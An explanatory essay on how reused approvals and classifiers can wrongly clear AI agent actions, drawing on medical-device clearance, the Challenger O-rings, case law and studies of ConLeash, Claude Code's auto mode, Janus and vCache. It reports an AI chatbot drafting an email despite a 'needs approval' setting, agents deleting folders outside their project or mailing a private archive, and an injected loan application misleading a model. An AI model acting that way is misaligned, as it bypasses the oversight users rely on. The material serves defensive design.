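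A matcher that checks fields one at a time can make the same mistake. The sales manager may have approved sending the internal price list to a colleague and the brochure to a customer. An email sending the price list to the customer could then pass because its attachment and recipient were each approved before. A fortiori reuse prevents this because a single precedent must cover the new case in every recorded respect.

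DePuy also made a version of the ASR for hip resurfacing. Because resurfacing was a new technique, that version needed premarket approval, which requires clinical testing of the device itself. The BMJ reports that the resurfacing version did not get approval in the US. Ardaugh and colleagues think a trial might have exposed the ASR's problems, since its higher revision rate was evident in the Australian registry after nine months.

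### Recalled predecessors

A device can serve as a predicate even after its manufacturer recalls it, unless the FDA formally removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded. In 2012 the head of the FDA's device center said the law required the agency to clear devices that cite an eligible predicate. In the terms used for court decisions, a recalled device keeps its practical authority after losing its theoretical authority.

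Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied devices given the FDA's most serious kind of recall, for problems likely to cause serious harm or death. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 56 had a predicate with the same kind of recall. Devices with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have this kind of recall later as matched devices without such a predicate.

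*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) covered 35,176 devices and included less serious recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 4,007 of the devices, or 11.4 percent. Devices whose cited predicates had a total of three or more ongoing recalls had a recall rate 9.3 percentage points higher than devices whose predicates had none. But only 0.8 percent of devices were in the group with three or more, so even if those predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for about 26 of the recalled devices.

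Links to distant ancestors are even harder to interpret. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* found that 32 of 51 recently cleared hip devices had a direct or indirect link to a device recalled for its design. Only 1.6 percent of hip devices since 1976 had such a recall, so a few recalled devices are linked to most of the recently cleared ones. That could mean design flaws spread widely, or that a link several generations back is weak evidence about a device. The study didn't test whether the 32 devices had inherited the flaws.

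### The defense of 510(k) and the proposed reforms

A critic of the study by Kadakia and colleagues told RAPS (2023) that a recall doesn't show that the original clearance was wrong. The cause may have been unforeseeable, or the product may have changed after clearance. A reviewer also can't consider a recall that hasn't happened yet. These points are fair, but they don't explain why recalls are so much more common among the descendants of recalled devices than among matched devices. Part of that gap may exist because some kinds of device are riskier whatever their ancestry.

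Defenders of 510(k) can also point out that most cleared devices are never recalled, and that clinical testing doesn't prevent recalls either. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade had serious recalls. This doesn't show that the stricter route is worse, because it handles more dangerous devices. Lefkovich and Rothenberg, who criticize 510(k), accept that laboratory tests usually control the risk from small changes. They also report that most academics think comparing a device with a single predicate gives significant assurance in most cases.

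Reformers have proposed several changes, some of which would also suit a store of approvals:

- **Test high-risk devices directly.** In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Redberg argues for both premarket approval and randomized trials. The equivalent for an email agent would be to send anything with a confidential attachment to a person, whatever precedents exist.
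- **Use newer predicates.** The FDA proposed this in 2018 but later accepted that it might not always make devices safer. Everhart and colleagues found fewer recalls when even the newest predicate was older, and Zhalechian and colleagues suggest that problems with a recent device may not have come to light. mem7 counts a clearance as a precedent immediately, before anyone could notice that it was a mistake.
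- **Compare with a standard.** Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway* describes an FDA option that relies on agreed performance standards in place of direct comparison with a predicate. A fixed standard doesn't move when another device passes it.
- **Choose predicates by their record.** In 2023 the FDA drafted advice to prefer predicates that still perform safely and have had no design-related recall. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists the final version as "Under Construction".

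Zhalechian and colleagues propose using a statistical model to predict each device's risk of recall. Their system would clear low-risk devices, reject high-risk ones and send the rest to FDA experts. They estimate that, on past submissions, this would have cut the recall rate by 32.9 percent and the experts' workload by 40.5 percent. But it would have rejected 12.1 percent of devices, and about seven in ten of those had no recorded recall. The estimate assumes that manufacturers would keep submitting the same kinds of device, although the researchers warn that some might start to hide risk factors.

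### Past flights as evidence of safety

An output cleared without a human decision might seem like a good precedent if nothing goes wrong afterwards. NASA reasoned this way about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

The O-rings had shown damage on earlier flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that 0.053 inches of erosion after the second flight didn't come up in the next flight's readiness reviews. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how NASA took each safe return as a reason to accept the same damage again. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so Feynman thought the damage should have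 counted as a warning.

On one flight, gas eroded an O-ring a third of the way into its radius. Because a test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compares this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the design allowed for no cracks.

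Feynman also found that the standard itself had moved. NASA seems to have started with a rule that an engine could run for a given time only if two sample engines had run twice as long without failure. It later applied the rule to separate parts. For certain turbine blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had already found a crack. Finally, some argued that a crack wasn't a failure unless the blade broke. The standard for auto-approval could drift in the same way if developers loosened the matcher whenever it produced too many approval prompts, even if the matcher compared every output with a human-approved original.

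The shuttle's successful flights were weak evidence that it was safe. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the engineers were right, the probability of the 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster was 79 percent (0.99²⁴). If the managers were right, it was almost 100 percent. The flight record therefore favored the managers' estimate by a factor of less than 1.3, while the eroded O-rings were strong evidence against it. A log that records only "flew safely" or "sent, no complaint" omits warning signs like the erosion, which are the stronger evidence.

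### When drift is legitimate

Gradual change through precedents isn't always a mistake. In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), the legal scholar Edward Levi describes how courts changed the law on dangerous products. In the nineteenth century, someone injured by a carelessly made product generally couldn't sue the manufacturer unless they had a contract with it. Courts made an exception for things dangerous in themselves, such as a loaded gun.

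In 1852 New York's highest court applied this idea to a jar of poison that a supplier had labeled as a harmless medicine. It refused to extend the exception to a saw's balance wheel in 1870 and a steam boiler in 1873, but it allowed claims over a badly built scaffold in 1882 and a coffee urn that exploded in 1909. *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* followed in 1916, after a wheel on Donald MacPherson's car collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick, but Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable. Under Cardozo's rule, a manufacturer has to take care if its product will clearly endanger people when carelessly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it.

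A car has little in common with a jar of poison, so a matcher that compared each case with the 1852 decision would not have matched MacPherson's. In that respect, the law moved as far from its starting point as the chain from the drug test to the cancer test did, but most lawyers consider the result an improvement.

The best reason for thinking so is that Cardozo's rule can be justified without the chain of earlier cases. Someone who has never heard of the scaffold or the coffee urn can still understand why a carmaker should check its wheels. If the cancer test was cleared only because it resembled the autoimmune software, its clearance had no such independent support. The same is true of an email that mem7 clears because it cleared the previous one.

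Court precedent also grew differently from a store of clearances. A judge heard both sides in each case and gave reasons. Some of the injured people lost, as in the balance wheel and boiler cases, and those refusals stayed on record for later courts to deal with. A matcher that stores only its clearances has no refusals to limit how far its approvals can move from the original ones.

Judging the courts this way may rely on hindsight, since in Levi's account judges kept using the phrase "inherently dangerous" while its meaning changed, and they may not have seen where the cases were leading. But a decision-maker can check for independent support at the time. The manager could compare the newest email with the original brochure email, without looking at the ones in between, and ask whether there is a good reason to send it. There is a good reason to send next year's brochure, because the company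 has made it public. For the lowest price that sales staff may accept, the only argument is that the previous email was almost the same.

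## Limiting an approval to what the reviewer accepted

Comparing each output with the original approval stops gradual drift, but the software also needs a boundary, which is a stated limit on what that approval covers, such as particular files, recipients and effects. Without one, a relevant difference can be missed even when the output matches exactly, as when `npm install` fetches different packages from one run to the next.

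### The same command in different circumstances

The command `git push origin main` sends a project's latest code to a server that the project's settings call `origin`. Anthropic notes that the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where the code goes, since code from a team's private repository shouldn't end up in a public one. A hash of the command still matches the approved one even if a colleague has since made the repository public or the settings now give a different address for `origin`.

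Before a push runs, Claude Code's auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier treats a destination as trusted only if the project had it when the session started.

A command's effect also depends on the state of the files. `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last committed version and discards later changes. This does no harm right after a commit, but it could erase a day's uncommitted work. Claude Code checks for uncommitted changes first and passes the result to the classifier. Some commands don't identify their target. If a forced delete refers to a folder through a variable, and nothing in the conversation gives the variable's value, the classifier blocks the command until it contains the actual path.

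Even a full path can lead to one file when the software checks it and another when a tool opens it. When a tool opens an approved file, Claude Code confirms that the path still leads to the approved location.

If c is a command and s is the state of everything it acts on, its effect is

e = f(c, s).

The developer who approved the command c judged its effect in the state at that time, f(c, s₀). An exact match guarantees only that the command is the same, and the state s may have changed. Reusing the approval is safe if the effect stays acceptable in every state likely to come up, or if the software also checks that the relevant parts of s match s₀.

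### Phone permissions and the first answer

Phone makers faced this problem about a decade ago. On iPhones and on Android 6.0 or later, the phone shows the user a prompt the first time an app requests a sensitive type of data, such as location. It then applies the user's answer to all of that app's later requests for the same data. This is close to mem7's rule with a threshold of one, if the app is treated as the agent and the type of data as the tool.

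In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues logged 27 million permission requests on the phones of 36 people over a week. About 75 percent came when the user had no sign that the app was running, mostly while the screen was off. Participants reviewed a sample of requests made while they were using their phones, and said they would have blocked 29 percent of those from visible apps and 43 percent of those from background apps. Someone who lets a map app read their location while looking at the map may not want it to continue after putting the phone away. But the phone couldn't prompt the user every time, because apps requested sensitive permissions about once every 20 seconds.

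In a larger study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) asked 131 people about once a day, through their phones, whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. The researchers then calculated how often each person's first answer for an app and a type of data failed to predict their later answers.

The median accuracy was about 85 percent. The first answer was right 93 percent of the time for people who allowed or refused nearly everything, but only 64 percent of the time for the 47 percent of people whose answers varied more.

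Also matching on whether the app was visible left the accuracy for this group at 64 percent, even though visibility influenced their answers. Recording a relevant circumstance may not be enough if the software still relies on a single answer for each combination. A statistical model that also used people's other answers, and answers from other users, wrongly allowed access in 4.2 percent of decisions, compared with 10.0 percent under the first-answer rule. However, it needed about twice as many prompts. The participants knew that their answers wouldn't block anything, so they may have refused more freely than they would have on a working prompt.

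The first request can also be unusually harmless. Wijesekera and colleagues cite their earlier finding that 79 percent of first-time requests revealed no sensitive information. For example, an app might first check only which location services the phone has. On Android 6.0, a user who allowed that check also allowed the app to read their location later, without another prompt.

### How ConLeash represents a boundary

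*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that lets users approve a boundary instead of a whole tool. It runs on the user's side, between an agent and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

ConLeash first reduces each tool call to a point with four dimensions:

φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩.

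Here lᵢ is the input scope (where the data comes from) and lₒ is the output sink (where it goes). The sensitivity τ records whether the data is sensitive, and E is the set of effects, such as reading, writing, deleting or running code. For example, reading a system password file brings sensitive data from the user's computer into the agent's working context and has the effect "read".

Each dimension has an order from narrow to broad. One exact file is narrower than its folder, and the folder is narrower than the whole computer. The internal network is narrower than the public internet. For sensitivity and effects, one set is narrower than another if it is a subset, so permission to read and write covers reading alone. A call φ falls within an approved boundary φ′ exactly when it does so in every dimension:

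φ ⊑ φ′ ⇔ lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′ and lₒ ⊑ lₒ′ and τ ⊆ τ′ and E ⊆ E′.

This resembles the result model from case law, but it uses ordered values instead of plain factors. A close fit in three dimensions can't make up for exceeding the boundary in the fourth, as it could with a similarity score.

ConLeash then blocks the call if it breaks a prohibition that the user has stated, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients", whatever else the user has approved. If the call breaks no prohibition and falls within an approved boundary, ConLeash runs it. Otherwise, it prompts the user. When several rules cover a call, ConLeash follows the most specific one, and if the most specific rules conflict, it prompts the user.

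The prompt lets the user choose how much to approve. For a file search, the choices might be this file or everything in its folder. The user's choice becomes a rule, which can cover more than the call that led to it but no more than the option the user picked.

ConLeash also tracks sensitive data from one call to the next. In an example by Li and colleagues, an agent answering a product inquiry has permission to email a brochure. It later finds a private file, compresses it and tries to email the archive. The archive has a new name and format, but it inherits the file's "sensitive" label, so the user's rule against sending private files still blocks the email.

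### The brochure email

Suppose the sales manager approves the first brochure email and chooses the option "files in the public brochures folder, to any outside recipient". The boundary then covers sending public files from that folder to the internet. The emails in the table differ only in the source and sensitivity of the attachment, because they all have the same effect and go to customers.

| New email | Attachment's folder | Recorded sensitivity | Result |
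|---|---|---|---|
| Same brochure, another customer | brochures | public | runs |
| Same brochure, new wording | brochures | public | runs |
| Price list from the finance folder | finance | sensitive | prompt |
| Price list misfiled among the brochures | brochures | sensitive | prompt |
| Misfiled price list that nobody labeled | brochures | public | runs |

The boundary clears the reworded email, because wording isn't one of the four dimensions, and it stops the ordinary price list email. But the last row is a false clearance. The containment check worked as designed, but the description of the file was wrong.

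The boundary may also be broader than the manager realized. "Any outside recipient" includes competitors and journalists, and a future file in the folder might be a draft that isn't ready for customers. The manager could limit the rule to one file and particular addresses, but would then get more prompts.

### What the tests of ConLeash measured

Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls based on 13 real MCP servers. A language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers reviewed them. ConLeash caught 99.4 percent of the calls that should have led to a prompt or a block, including every call that exceeded an approved boundary. The calls it missed violated prohibitions that its rule language couldn't fully express, such as one against adding outsiders to calendar events.

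The researchers derived the benchmark's correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether the software assigns each call the right position in the four dimensions. It doesn't test whether a careful reviewer would object to the calls that ConLeash clears, so the 99.4 percent figure doesn't measure how well it prevents false clearances.

A second test used 50 real work sessions from six developers at two companies. Among 1,435 tool calls, the researchers identified 291 that went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash detected 278 of them, or 95.5 percent. "Always allow" permissions for a whole tool detected none. Claude Code's auto mode stopped 6, or 2.1 percent, but it checks whether an action is dangerous, and many actions that go beyond the user's approval are harmless.

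One of the crossings that auto mode missed shows why a boundary can still matter. An agent had been working in one project's folder and later deleted a folder in another project. Auto mode allowed the deletion because it treats local file operations as generally safe. ConLeash would have prompted the user, because the user's permission covered only the first project.

Stopping 278 of 1,435 calls also means prompting the user on about 19 percent of them, slightly more than the 15.8 percent of calls for which Kiro asks permission. Users who chose wide boundaries would get fewer prompts. The researchers don't report how many needless prompts ConLeash would have added in these sessions.

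Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary permission dialog on tasks such as fixing code and sending email. They chose "always allow" within a boundary in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash, and "always allow" for the whole tool in 13.3 percent with the ordinary dialog. ConLeash ran 41.9 percent of calls without a prompt because they fell within a boundary the user had already set. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

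The study shows that people will use limited permissions if a prompt offers them, but not that they choose the right limits. Before the experiment, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. Boundary options give an inattentive user more to read, and if the user picks the widest one without thinking, the software will apply it. The sample was also small, and one of the researchers supervised each session.

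### The model that fills in the dimensions

The containment check always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but a language model supplies most of those inputs by reading the tool's description and the call's arguments. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply to the model's description of the call, which may not match what the call does.

The model can classify too strictly or too leniently. In the benchmark, it sometimes placed a later call in a stricter category than an earlier call to the same tool, which caused an unnecessary prompt. If it labeled a confidential price list as public, ConLeash could clear an email with the list attached. This is the missing-factor problem from the case law models, except that the field exists and contains the wrong value.

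A company can reduce this risk by relying less on the model. A document system could supply the confidentiality labels, and developers could write down the effects of each standard tool in advance. ConLeash uses such prewritten descriptions for known tools and the model as a fallback. This would also save time, since extracting the dimensions takes 4.69 seconds per call, while the policy check takes about 8 milliseconds.

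ConLeash can't represent limits that don't fit into the four dimensions, such as "allow this for today". In the live part of the user study, it correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote in their own words, and failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

### Limits on saved rules in Claude Code

Claude Code restricts which approvals a user can save. According to Anthropic's documentation, a prompt includes "don't ask again" only when it can show everything that the option would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve only the current action and has to write any broader rule separately.

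Where possible, the saved rule also covers only part of the command. If a user approves `git status && npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` alone, because `git status` never needed approval. When a user saves an approval for a file whose name contains an asterisk, Claude Code treats the asterisk as an ordinary character, so the rule doesn't apply to other files.

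Rules based on a command's text remain imprecise. In its documentation, Anthropic warns against trying to limit web requests by writing a permitted address into a command pattern. A server can redirect a request, so the command's text doesn't determine where the request ends up. Anthropic recommends a separate web tool that checks the site's name, or a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach regardless of the command's text.

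Users can undo much of this care by writing broad rules. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. It says 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules such as `python:*`, which are practically equivalent because a Python program can do almost anything. It isn't clear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users, which would mean nearly all the rule writers had a very broad rule, or shares of the rule writers, which would mean about half did.

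Other settings show the same preference for fewer prompts. Sixty-two percent of users had chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

Auto mode suspends these very broad rules because they would let commands run without the classifier's review. Narrow rules, such as one for exactly `npm test`, still apply. The broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

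Auto mode also limits approvals that users give in conversation. To lift a block on overwriting code on a shared server, the user has to name the branch (the line of development) that the push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. The approval covers one action unless the user makes clear that it also applies in future. Prohibitions stay in force until the user withdraws them. But the classifier reads them from the conversation each time, so one can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic advises users who need certainty to write a deny rule instead.

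### Binding and expiry

The strictest limit ties an approval to one proposal. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents handling money. (This Janus is unrelated to the permission assistant of the same name that Yan discusses.) Before a controlled step such as a payment, the agent declares the facts of the proposal, including the amount. Janus records these facts along with the answer from a person or a checking program.

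An early version of Janus tied each approval to an attempt at a step but let the facts of that attempt change afterward. In a test, someone approved an amount of 100, the proposal then changed to 1,000,000, and Janus counted the approval for the new amount. The system's audit missed this because it checked each decision only against the facts recorded with that decision. Each record was valid on its own, and only comparing the records would have revealed the change.

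Arslan fixed this by freezing the proposal when Janus sends it for approval. Later reviews found five more gaps, including one that let an answer count even if it arrived before the question. An approval store needs the same protection, because an entry reading "attempt 12: approved" is useless as a precedent unless it also preserves what attempt 12 contained.

The principle is older than AI agents. Arslan cites European payment rules, under which a customer's authorization becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes. Arslan also cites a system called Cordon, which ties an approval to a particular transaction, action, destination and time period.

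Like ConLeash, Janus depends on an accurate description. In one test, a loan application asked for 40,000 euros, but text in the application led the model to declare 4,000. Janus could check only the declared amount. Arslan had a program approve every application. Janus still refused every loan whose declared amount exceeded the lender's limit, but it paid out 4,000 euros on this application.

Binding an approval to a single proposal prevents all reuse, including mistaken reuse. An email agent needs an approval broader than that but narrower than approval of the whole tool. The manager could approve sending a particular brochure, identified by its hash, to up to 100 existing customers until the end of the month.

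The hash would catch edits to the brochure, while the expiry date is for changes that the software can't detect. Suppose that events that would change the manager's mind, such as a legal dispute with a customer, happen at random and on average once a year. The chance that at least one has happened after t days is

1 − e^(−t/365).

The risk that the event has happened since the approval is about 8 percent after 30 days and 63 percent after a year. A short expiry date reduces this risk but brings back prompts, most of them unnecessary. Checking for the event directly, such as by looking up whether the customer is in a dispute, avoids those unnecessary prompts if the company keeps suitable records.

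Users should also be able to withdraw an approval early. Michael and Roesner found that only 6 of the 21 permission systems they surveyed clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and 2 of those allowed it only between sessions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app for users to withdraw access to a folder after granting it. New sessions started without the permission, but reopened sessions kept it.

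### Explicit boundaries or a fresh review

Researchers and companies disagree about whether to develop better limits on what an approval covers or have a model review every action from scratch. A fresh review doesn't need precedents, so it avoids many of the problems with reusing approvals. The model can consider the current files, the destination, what the user asked for, and circumstances that no rule covers.

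Li and colleagues object that a model's decisions are hard to inspect, can vary from one run to the next and don't reflect what a particular user has agreed to. All 16 participants in their study said they would side with ConLeash if it called for a prompt about an action that auto mode classified as safe. But people can easily favor caution in a hypothetical question, and their answers don't show how they would feel after the tenth such prompt.

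Michael and Roesner raise a related complaint about transparency. They set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for a tool, and it still created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. No setting required a prompt every time, so the user's only alternative was to block the tool completely.

Anthropic's main argument for review is that people don't maintain good boundaries in practice. The figures on broad rules support this, as does the finding that testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A precise rule language doesn't limit approvals if people use it to write rules that allow everything.

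A reviewing model also makes mistakes, but developers can reduce them for all users at once. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public and whether files had uncommitted changes. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed and missed about 2 percent of those the old one caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

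Anthropic cautions that the attacks were deliberately difficult and that 7 percent is not the miss rate in ordinary use. The figure may be less informative than the source of the improvement, which was giving the classifier facts that the text of a command leaves out. Setting an approval's boundary requires many of the same facts.

A boundary establishes whether the user's permission covers an action, while a review estimates whether the action is harmful. Li and colleagues call ConLeash and auto mode complementary, but the benefit of combining them depends on how a developer does it.

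Suppose a boundary check wrongly clears 5 percent of harmful actions and a reviewing model wrongly clears 7 percent. If an action must pass both, and their mistakes are independent, 0.35 percent of harmful actions get through (0.05 × 0.07). If their mistakes overlap, for example because both rely on the same wrong label for a file, the figure could be as high as 5 percent. If passing either one is enough, about 12 percent get through when the mistakes are independent (1 − 0.95 × 0.93).

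Auto mode generally uses the weaker combination for saved permissions, since an action that matches a narrow allow rule usually runs without going to the classifier. This saves time and is reasonable for running a project's tests. An email with an attachment can't be taken back once it is sent, so a company could require both the boundary and the review to approve it, and refer it to the manager if either did not.

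## Measuring false clearances: guarantees, abstention and audits

A company that uses both a boundary and a review still has to find out how often bad outputs get past them. It can choose a matcher with a mathematical limit on its errors, have the matcher send uncertain cases to a person, or recheck a sample of the cleared outputs.

### A threshold for each stored answer

Researchers have worked on such limits mainly for semantic caches, which reuse stored answers to similar questions. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) notes that the scores of right and wrong matches overlap heavily and that the best threshold varies between stored items, so a single threshold works badly for a whole cache. vCache (2025) therefore learns a separate threshold for each stored answer, and its operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate, δ.

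When a new question arrives, vCache finds the closest stored one and either reuses its answer or runs the model again. If it runs the model, it can check whether the stored answer would have been right, and it records the result along with the similarity s. From these records it fits a curve for that stored answer:

P(correct | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t))).

Here t is the similarity at which the stored answer is right half the time, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises. A few records can't fix t precisely, so vCache uses a deliberately pessimistic value. Let α be the resulting cautious estimate that the stored answer is right for the new question. In simplified form, vCache then runs the model again with probability

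ρ = max(0, 1 − δ / (1 − α)).

The user gets a wrong answer only if vCache reuses a stored answer that is wrong. The probability of this is at most (1 − ρ)(1 − α), and the formula for ρ keeps that product at or below δ. For example, if δ is 5 percent and α is 0.8, vCache runs the model 75 percent of the time and reuses the stored answer the other 25 percent. Up to a fifth of the reused answers may be wrong, which is 5 percent of all answers.

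The limit is guaranteed only if the chance of a correct match follows a curve of this shape, later questions resemble the recorded ones, and the recorded results are right.

### Few errors, but few matches

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, November 2026) reports a test of vCache's rule on three public sets of questions. Errors stayed far below the target at every setting, but the cache answered at most 3.57 percent of requests. The table gives the results for a target of 5 percent. The last column is the second divided by the first.

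| Questions | Answered from the cache | Wrong answers, as a share of all requests | Wrong answers, as a share of cached answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena prompts | 3.37% | 0.15% | 4% |
| Search queries | 2.64% | 0.54% | 20% |
| Quora questions | 0.58% | 0.43% | 74% |

On the Quora questions, vCache easily met its target even though about three quarters of the answers it reused were marked wrong. This is possible because the target applies to all requests, including the 99 percent for which the model generated new answers. The true share of reused answers that were wrong is probably lower, since a human check found that many acceptable matches with high similarity are labelled as errors in these tests.

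False clearances can be counted as a share of all outputs or of cleared outputs, and a promise of "under 5 percent errors" could mean either. A sales manager needs the share of all outputs to know how many bad emails will go out per thousand proposed, and the share of cleared outputs to decide whether a match is a good reason to skip review.

The cache answered so few requests because vCache learns a separate threshold for each stored item. It reuses an answer only after that item has been the closest match for at least four later questions, all of which the model has to answer itself. Different wordings of one question often matched different stored copies, so few copies reached four matches. Under the same rule, the manager would have to review at least four more emails for each approved one before that approval could clear another email.

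A plain threshold of 0.97 answered 72.8 percent of the LMArena prompts from the cache, with errors on 5.16 percent of requests. vCache answered only 3.37 percent from the cache, so the plain threshold is far more useful to anyone who can tolerate the errors. But a developer can find a threshold that works this well only by testing it on labeled matches, and there is no guarantee that it will work as well on the next set of questions.

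Adding a judge that checks uncertain matches could raise the share. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* proposes one but tests it with the benchmark's own answers in place of a real judge. Xin and Abouelseoud found that with a perfect judge, the cache answered up to 20.6 percentage points more of the LMArena prompts than with a plain threshold at the same error rate, and up to 27.9 points more of the search queries. With a small ready-made model as the judge, the gain on the LMArena prompts was only 0.9 to 3.1 points. On the search queries, that model did worse than the plain threshold at five of six settings. A developer who tested an approval system with a perfect judge would likewise overestimate the system.

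### Agreement with the model, or with the truth

vCache normally counts a stored answer as correct if it agrees with what the model answers now. If the model makes the same mistake twice, vCache records a success.

In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) built their own version of vCache and tested it on questions that take several steps to answer from a database of facts, some of which changed during the test. The five models they used were right 8 to 38 percent of the time on their own. Of the answers the cache reused, 62 to 92 percent were wrong, depending on the model.

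The cache still met its guarantee, which limits only how often its answers disagree with the model's. With the most accurate model and a target of 2 percent, 37.7 percent of answers were correct, compared with 37.9 percent when the model answered every question afresh. When Zhou and colleagues instead labeled matches by checking them against the true answers, the share of questions answered from the cache fell to 3 percent.

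This version used a smaller embedding model than the original, and the questions were unusually hard for the models. A cache for a model that is right 95 percent of the time would reuse far fewer wrong answers, but it would repeat the remaining mistakes in the same way.

A guarantee that a matcher will agree with past approvals has the same limitation. Suppose the matcher's decisions differ from those of the company's usual reviewer on at most a share δ of outputs, and the usual reviewer's differ from a careful reviewer's on a share r. The matcher's decisions can then differ from the careful reviewer's on a share as large as δ + r, and the guarantee limits only δ.

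Even a small δ can be worthless when dangerous outputs are rare. If 1 percent of outputs are dangerous and reviewers stop 13.6 percent of those, as Anthropic's testers did, they stop 0.136 percent of all outputs. A matcher that cleared every dangerous output could disagree with them on only that 0.136 percent. Where people approve 97 percent of requests, a matcher that cleared everything without comparing it to past approvals would disagree with them only 3 percent of the time, which meets a 5 percent target.

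### When the outputs change

The assumption that later cases resemble earlier ones fails under selection. Suppose a company sets δ at 1 percent and uses vCache's rule on its email agent. Of the ordinary emails with 0.97 similarity to an approved one, 99.5 percent are fine to send, and the cautious estimate α reaches 0.99. The formula then gives ρ = 0, so the software clears all such emails.

The limit was correct for the emails the agent used to write. If the agent later adopts the approved wording for everything, one in ten emails at that similarity might carry internal prices, which is ten times the target error rate. The software won't detect this, because vCache's rule collects new results only when it doesn't reuse a stored answer, and at this similarity it now always reuses one.

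Ordinary change can have a similar effect. Xin and Abouelseoud trained a small model to judge matches between questions that customers sent to the cable company Comcast on Twitter. The share of uncertain matches that were good rose from 1.0 percent in the earlier messages to 5.2 percent in the later ones. On the later messages, the model ranked a good match above a bad one 86 percent of the time before training, but only 68 percent after training on the earlier messages. The same training helped for Amazon's support messages, where the share of good matches stayed steady.

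A simple statistical test on the labels detected the change at Comcast about 60 percent of the way through the later messages, and it raised no false alarm for Amazon. But the test needs correct labels for recent matches. A company can get these labels for cleared outputs only by continuing to check some of them, even when match confidence is high.

### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

A matcher can also abstain, sending a case to a person instead of deciding it. The permission-prediction system of Wu and colleagues was right 85.1 percent of the time overall, and 94.4 percent of the time when it decided only cases where its confidence was at least 0.91. Those cases made up only 25.9 percent of the requests, so people would still have to answer the other 74.1 percent. The system's accuracy on that remainder works out to about 82 percent.

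The test also left out many of the difficult cases. Participants could answer "always share" or "never share", or they could answer yes or no for that one request and be asked again next time. Wu and colleagues tested the system only on the "always" and "never" answers, which were fewer than half of all answers. The 25.9 percent is therefore a share of the requests that people were willing to settle permanently.

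Wrongly allowing sharing is also worse than wrongly refusing it. Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 5,244 allowed sharing and 2,319 refused it. When the system decided every case, it predicted "allow" for 15.2 percent of the refusals, or about 350. These errors would release data that someone wanted to keep private, whereas a wrong "deny" causes at most an inconvenience. A developer could require more confidence for "allow" than for "deny", but users would then see more prompts.

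Average accuracy can also hide users for whom the system works badly, and a guarantee about the average would do little for them. With no abstention, the system was right every time for 12.7 percent of users but only 49 percent of the time for one user, whose willingness to share varied widely by subject.

The source of the confidence score matters too. The part of the system that compares people with similar histories reached 95.8 percent accuracy on the 27.3 percent of requests where it was most confident. A language model given only the user's own history and profile reached 89.9 percent on the 18.8 percent of requests selected by its stated confidence. So the language model's stated confidence was a poorer guide to which requests to automate than the pattern in other people's answers.

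When the software is uncertain about a case, it abstains and sends the case to a person, whose answers can improve later predictions. But abstention produces no labels for the cases that the software clears with high confidence, which is where false clearances occur, so a company needs to audit those cases.

### What a 5 percent audit catches

Suppose software clears 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrongly, and the company has a reviewer re-examine a random 5 percent. If the audit covers a share p of clearances and the reviewer recognizes a share d of the false ones, each false clearance has a chance pd of being caught. The chance of catching at least one out of n is

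1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

The table uses two values of d from Anthropic's experiment: 13.6 percent for its testers and 89 percent for its classifier.

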